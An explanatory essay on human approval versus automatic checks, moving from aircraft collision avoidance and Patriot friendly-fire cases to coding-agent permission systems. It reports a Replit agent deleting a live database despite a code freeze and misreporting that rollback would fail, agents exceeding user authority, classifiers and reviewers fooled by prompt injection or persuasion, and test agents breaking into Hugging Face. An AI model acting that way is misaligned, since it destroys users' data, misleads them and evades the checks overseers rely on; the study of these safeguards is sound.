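ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is closer to learned software than TCAS is. Katz (2025) includes it among the collision avoidance systems that regulators have accepted. Its designers specify penalties for collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals, along with a statistical model of how aircraft move. A computer works out the best action for each situation in advance and stores the results in a table. For example, if the penalty for a collision is a million times the penalty for an alert, and an alert would reduce the chance of a collision by 1 in 100,000, the alert's expected benefit is ten times its penalty. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft about once a second and looks up the best action, which may be to do nothing.

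For airliners, the pilot still carries out the command. The designers hope that fewer unnecessary alerts will improve safety, and pilots would probably trust the remaining ones more. Since March 2025, a European Union (2025) regulation has allowed the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to the current TCAS. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not said clearly when equipment would be available. A version for drones, ACAS Xu, can also order turns, but Europe had not yet approved it.

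## Patriot air defence in 2003: mistaken firings with and without a human decision

A false alarm from a collision-avoidance system usually causes only an unnecessary climb, but one in air defence can cause a friendly aircraft to be shot down. Armed forces have still let some air-defence weapons fire by themselves for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the American Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx systems among those that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions.

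The usual justification for automating Patriot is that missiles leave people too little time to act and may be too numerous for them to handle. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, is mostly critical of how the Army automated it. But in *Patriot Wars* he accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to take part directly, and that a mass attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

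Suppose ten missiles appear together, each 60 seconds from impact, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target. The crew has 40 seconds to approve launches. If each approval takes 10 seconds, the crew can approve four, and six missiles get through. If only one missile appears, the crew can spend all 40 seconds checking it. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for automatic firing depends on how many missiles arrive together as well as how fast they arrive.

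### Two ways to fire

Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, combines radar, computers and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, which is approval before action. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is supervision with veto. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A country in a nuclear war will accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse. The Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on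 it, but he says the warning had no effect.

### The Tornado: a crew that fired

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence after an identification signal got no reply.

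Identification friend or foe (IFF) works rather like a password. A ground unit sends a signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and its crew didn't know. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that this left them with one source of identification. This is similar to MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

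Accounts of the loss give different dates. The missile hit at 23:48 on 22 March by the military's clock, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates are correct. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives 24 March, which looks like an early error. It also repeats a report that the Tornado missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft, but the British board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. CBS-11, whose reporters were with Patriot units in Kuwait, claimed that the Tornado had appeared on the screen as a ballistic missile. The British board is probably the better source because it had witness statements from both countries.

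The word "autonomous" has caused more confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", which means it was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired. The British investigators write that the crew launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired, and that they had acted within the rules and without negligence.

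### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready, which in principle restored human approval.

Late on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. UPI (2003) reported that one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had told his family in his last e-mail that avoiding Patriot missiles was among his top concerns. An E-3C radar aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. According to CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, Patriot failed to match its own tracks to the E-3C's and listed the jets as unknown. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.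 An operator ordered the batteries to get ready without first examining the track. A few seconds later the system fired, killing White.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as it had a launcher available.

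The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch. The difference probably comes from Central Command's wording. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. The director unknowingly gave approval.

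The staff also had reports of an incoming missile from two batteries, and according to The Washington Post, each report made everyone more confident in the other. But *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that didn't exist. The batteries may therefore have agreed because of this fault. Hawley believes the interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

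### One in five, or one in 20,000

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18%. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence asked the Army Research Laboratory how this had happened, and the paper summarises the answer.

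Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate. By a standard statistical calculation, two out of 11 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements, but it includes an incident in which Patriot didn't fire. An American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, mistaking it for an enemy system. Nobody was hurt.

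The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board acknowledged that these missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, didn't break up in flight.

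The board also counted 41,000 coalition flights. The same two mistakes therefore amount to one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 flights, which sounds much better than 18%. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare error makes up a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, two mistakes would have been about 1% of engagements.

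This suggests that the automatic mode was poorly suited to that war, and the board agreed. It thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures would be needed in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles in 30 days, and it recommended giving operators more control.

The Army researchers traced the problem to Patriot's design. In what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", designers automated functions without enough thought for the people who would have to handle the remaining tasks. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were, whether operators could do them, or how to train operators for them. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but training did not cover this. Official policy instead encouraged automation bias by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training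 for relying on rote drills, and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he has some reason to see the losses as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board, the British investigators and the Army's board each criticised either the training or the crews' trust in the system.

### Would a ban on automatic firing have helped?

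Some people conclude from 2003 that Patriot should never have been able to fire by itself. The shooting down of the F/A-18 supports this, because in semi-automatic mode the director's order would only have prepared the launchers. Somebody would then have had to authorise the shot, and might have noticed that an E-3C was tracking the target as a friendly aircraft. But they might still have approved the shot, since two batteries had classified the target as a missile.

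A ban on automatic firing would not have saved the Tornado, because people decided to fire at it. CNA describes other incidents from the same war that involved no automatic weapon. Near Basra, two American A-10 pilots saw something orange on a convoy and wondered if it was a panel marking friendly vehicles. Their controller told them there were no friendly forces nearby, so they decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in the invasion. That figure can't be compared directly with Patriot's 18%, which is a share of engagements, but it shows that human decisions did not reliably prevent friendly fire.

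People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, more time than the crew in Kuwait had. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate it during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. In the 1970s an engineer had argued unsuccessfully for adding that figure to the display.

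Requiring approval can also make a defence too slow. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

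### What the person at the console could add

The other common lesson is that a person adds little if they have only the machine's classification and a few seconds to decide. The Tornado is the clearest case. The Patriot crew had one check, the identification signal, but the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile, and a real missile wouldn't have replied either. The crew therefore learned almost nothing from the check that they didn't already know from the symbol on the screen.

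Still, the Ministry of Defence found that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had been able to see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. It also found that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But if a real anti-radiation missile had been a minute away, waiting could have killed them.

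Some evidence suggests that people with outside knowledge did intervene. A reporter whose account appears in the AI Incident Database was in a Patriot command post, where everyone was staring intently at their screens, when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" CBS-11 reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, most of them did not end in a launch, though it isn't clear how often people prevented a launch and how often the system corrected itself.

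The E-3C had correctly identified the F/A-18, but the operator had not been monitoring the data that would have shown this. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. That seems right for both losses, even though the crew decided to fire in one and the computer fired in the other.

People could have made some of the most useful decisions before any engagement. The British board thought the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, so any warning of such an attack would have been false. Planners couldn't have known that beforehand, but they had days or weeks, rather than a minute, in which they could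 have narrowed the criteria. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

CNA found that this kind of preparation worked in Afghanistan. From 2009, international forces put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, and the missions appeared no less effective. However, these were mostly ground operations against people, and CNA had no comparison group to isolate the effect of the planning.

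### What the Army changed

The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so that nobody can approve a shot by accident while preparing a launcher.

| Setting | What makes Patriot fire |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator authorises the shot |
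| Automatic, launchers ready | Nothing further, unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Someone switches a launcher to ready, for whatever reason |
| Weapon Safe | An operator consents to engaging that target |

Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach operators to question the computer's classification. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every crew test its aircraft's identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure.

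Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not substantially longer, that the Army still moved people to new jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience that could mean little more than somebody sitting at the console.

### The Red Sea, 2024

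The same kind of mistake happened again on 22 December 2024, this time during an actual missile attack. Yemen's Houthi forces were attacking an American carrier group in the Red Sea when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at a US Navy F/A-18 that was serving as a tanker. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet had been mistaken for another Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected safely. The ship almost shot down a second F/A-18, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

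Navy investigators found that a cascading series of problems led to the shooting. A crew most needs a machine's speed during an attack with several missiles, but friendly aircraft are also likely to be flying nearby then. Automatic firing would give the crew less to do, but it would not correct a wrong identification.

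## Coding agents: approving each command, or letting an automatic check decide

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to judge one target. People using a coding agent can usually take as long as they like over each command, but they may have to judge hundreds a day.

A coding agent writes and changes software. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and tries again if they fail. It does much of this through *shell commands*, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command may only list the files in a folder, or it may delete the folder, send its contents to a stranger or alter a database that customers are using.

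### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted his live production database anyway.

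Lemkin thought he had approval before action, but his requirement was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Because no separate control held the command back until he agreed, the agent had direct execution in practice. Knight Capital similarly had a $2 million position limit that no machine enforced.

The agent then replied that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. If he had trusted the reply, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

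News reports emphasized the agent's confessions. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". Such confessions are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode. The separation is probably the most useful, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if the user isn't paying attention. Better rollback limits the damage from a deletion. The planning mode is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, since the agent can propose changes but not make them.

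### The choices in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Users can choose how much it does without asking, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Who or what checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | The user approves each action |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder | The user approves each action |
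| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit | The user approves a plan before any editing starts |
| Auto | Anything that an automatic check allows | A second model judges the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Read files and take actions on a list made beforehand | Claude Code refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

Users can also run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with preset limits on which files and networks a command can reach. Sandboxes work alongside most of the modes. Anthropic recommends bypassing permissions only inside one, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. Sandboxes need upkeep, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and a task that requires the internet needs an exception to the isolation.

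### Approval fatigue

Manual mode tends to cause approval fatigue because most of its prompts are harmless, even though it looks like the safest choice for anyone who doesn't want to maintain a sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

Careful reviewers could also produce that figure. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that starts a language such as Python, and those commands can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

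*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

When a company's coding agent asks users to approve every command, some users approve without checking and others turn the prompts off. An automatic check therefore has to do better than the review these users actually provide, rather than better than an ideal reviewer.

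### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Based on the company's documentation and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it works roughly like this:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run.
2. The agent can read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without a further check. Developers normally keep a history of those files, so they can review the edits and undo them.
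3. A second model, called the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers it again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

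The second look in step 3 is meant to reduce false alarms. Anthropic tried the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick pass blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the quick pass to 17% after the full process.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad command, which partly addresses the worry about persuasive AI advisers. Leaving out the files and pages protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. But it also deprives the classifier of some context. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my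 job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search or guessed it.

Three blocks in a row are unlikely to happen by chance. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, it would block three given harmless actions in a row about six times in 100 million. Either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the classifier wrongly blocks actions that are normal in the user's set-up, and in both cases a person can help. The limit of twenty is easier to reach by chance, since 5,000 harmless actions would produce about twenty false alarms. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent can carry on with other work.

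Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

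The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in this table follow from these.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
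| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed about the same.

The six commands in the top row supply the "extra share" in the approval rule, the part of all harmful actions that a person catches and the automatic check misses. Six out of 1,053 is 0.57%. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is harmful and that each harmful command costs $10,000. Adding a prompt on top of auto mode is then worth

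0.001 × $10,000 × 0.0057 = $0.057,

or about 6 cents a command. At $60 an hour, that pays for less than four seconds of the user's time, and nobody can check a command properly in four seconds.

The answer depends on the other terms. Without an automatic check, the testers' whole 13.6% would count, and a prompt would be worth $1.36, or more than a minute of attention, so manual prompts were better than nothing. If a harmful command could cost $1 million, for instance because it touches a production database, a prompt on top of auto mode would be worth $5.70, or almost six minutes of attention. The extra share could also rise if the software asked less often. A reviewer who was still alert and caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode missed would have an extra share of 5.5%, which would just about cover the cost of half a minute of their time even at $10,000 a mistake.

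Six is a small count, so the true share could easily be twice as high. Even then, the routine prompt wouldn't be worthwhile, because its benefit would justify spending only about seven seconds on it.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to support a decision it had already made. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command. A developer who could lose a month of work would probably check more carefully. But the testers knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

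The 17% and 5% figures come from different testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to get through 50 prompts, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. The direction of the change still fits other research on people who supervise reliable machines.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and real overreach is often subtler. For its March test, Anthropic collected 52 actions from its employees' sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%, so auto mode's 11% miss rate in August doesn't show that it had improved.

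In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes, and the classifier mistook that request for permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Some of the 52 cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people working on their own projects do stop overreach. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

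The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions. But people may choose manual mode for their riskiest work. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the software flagged one manual session in 1,000 and one auto session in 300, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions per million in manual mode and 80 per million in auto mode.

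Anthropic adds that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more finished changes. But these users chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive. He, Agarwal and colleagues found that early adopters of AI tools at one software company had been producing far more than other developers before they adopted the tools.

### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

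Part of the reason is step 2. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command for a clean-up job was missing, for example, the agent often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect. But the classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions among the 160 it judged, and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made every request ambiguous and most real requests aren't, but their result is a reasonable warning to anyone who gives an agent vague instructions.

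A second group, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), suspected that the text of a command is the wrong thing to judge. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a standard command for deleting a project's temporary files and rebuilding the project. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove only temporary files in one project but also remove the source code in another. Because the command looks identical in both, neither a classifier nor a person reading a prompt could tell the safe case from the dangerous one. The Patriot crew was in a similar position when it queried a target that wouldn't have replied either way.

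Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace. Software records which files changed, which passwords the command read and which connections it attempted, then summarizes this in a short report. A model compares the report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves. Otherwise, it restores the earlier copy and explains the problem to the agent. The median check takes 3.2 seconds.

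Wu and colleagues tried this on 682 development requests that could lead to harm, and on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. They also built a harmless version of each of the 102 tasks.

| | Harm in the 682 requests | Harm in the 102 hidden-danger tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
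| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode did only slightly better than no check, but the version tested differed from the one Anthropic sells because the agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models. The run without a check also used different software around the agent. The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner, because Wu and colleagues changed only the method of checking. They were testing their own invention, though, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper worked.

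Caper can't take back anything that leaves the computer, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. Staging works for files and databases that a machine can copy, but not for an e-mail or a payment.

Some critics worry more about prompt injection than about honest mistakes. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check running. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than trying a new one. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August an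 outside researcher got past the check in most of a small number of runs, using an attack that wasn't in the commissioned set.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't make people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, an approach that doesn't depend on a person or a machine recognising a bad command.

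### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its agent Codex in April 2026. It relies more on the sandbox. Codex works freely inside set limits, and a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
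- After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 questions, which would take six hours at 30 seconds each. With three questions, the user could spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stopping rule similar to Anthropic's. Codex interrupts its work after its automatic reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer can read the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages to the user. This gives it more context, but also gives an attacker or a persuasive agent more ways to influence it.

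In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This is close to Anthropic's 89%, but the tests were different, so the figures don't show which product is safer. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review on, compared with 19% when the model had full access and no review. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

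Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also say the reviewer isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. In its documentation, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox when too many routine actions need review.

### Plans and single commands

In plan mode, Claude Code explores a project and writes a plan, which the user accepts or rejects before any editing starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual commands.

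The gap shows that people are reading the plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan when they would prefer another design, and most commands should be approved.

Users can also help at this stage because they know what they want, and the classifier's typical mistake was to misjudge that. A patient who tells an insulin pump about lunch has the same advantage. Reading one plan for five minutes also takes a fifth of the time needed to check 50 commands for 30 seconds each, and the user does it while fresh.

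A good plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the user asked the agent to update a database with the project's own tool. Any reasonable person would have approved that plan, but the tool also deleted three tables. An automatic check of the effects caught this because the database shrank. It seems sensible to have people judge the aim and limits of the work and have machines check the individual commands. However, Anthropic's experiment tested only commands, so it can't show how many people would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

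Users can state limits while they discuss the plan. If someone writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't send its changes to the shared copy of the project, auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so the limit is lost if the instruction is cut. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that the software enforces, a protection Lemkin didn't have.

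Some actions still justify asking a person for approval. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode for most of their work. One checks every action by hand when the agent works on production systems. Another reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted, and a third has set auto mode not to approve e-mails or chat messages. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, their exceptions match the approval rule, since each covers actions that affect other people and are hard to undo.

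Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB makes a similar argument about banking in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. He would reserve human review for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, but admits that the industry still needs evidence on where human checks catch real problems.

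### More code than people can read

Software teams have another check after the agent finishes. A developer submits a set of changes, called a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main program. Faster agents make this check harder to keep up with, too.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling finished pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The company met the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

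Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company used automatic review for most of the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

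The shares don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but people couldn't keep up with the increase in pull requests.

This hasn't caused any obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that their measures can miss defects, breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no spending limit on AI tools. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish exactly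 how much of the increase AI caused. Its more cautious estimate is a 46% rise rather than a doubling.

Public projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source work at 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the rising number of pull requests is pushing teams towards AI review.

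Automatic reviewers can also wear people out. OpenAI has AI review every pull request, and it accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after the increase. The records don't show how carefully the reviewers read those changes. The company could test this by planting faulty changes among the real ones, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and counting how many its reviewers stop.

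## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: agents faster than the people watching them

Automatic checks on an agent's actions help only when they are turned on. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards turned off. During the tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff were supervising the agents and could veto their actions, but they didn't shut the tests down until six days after the attack had ended.

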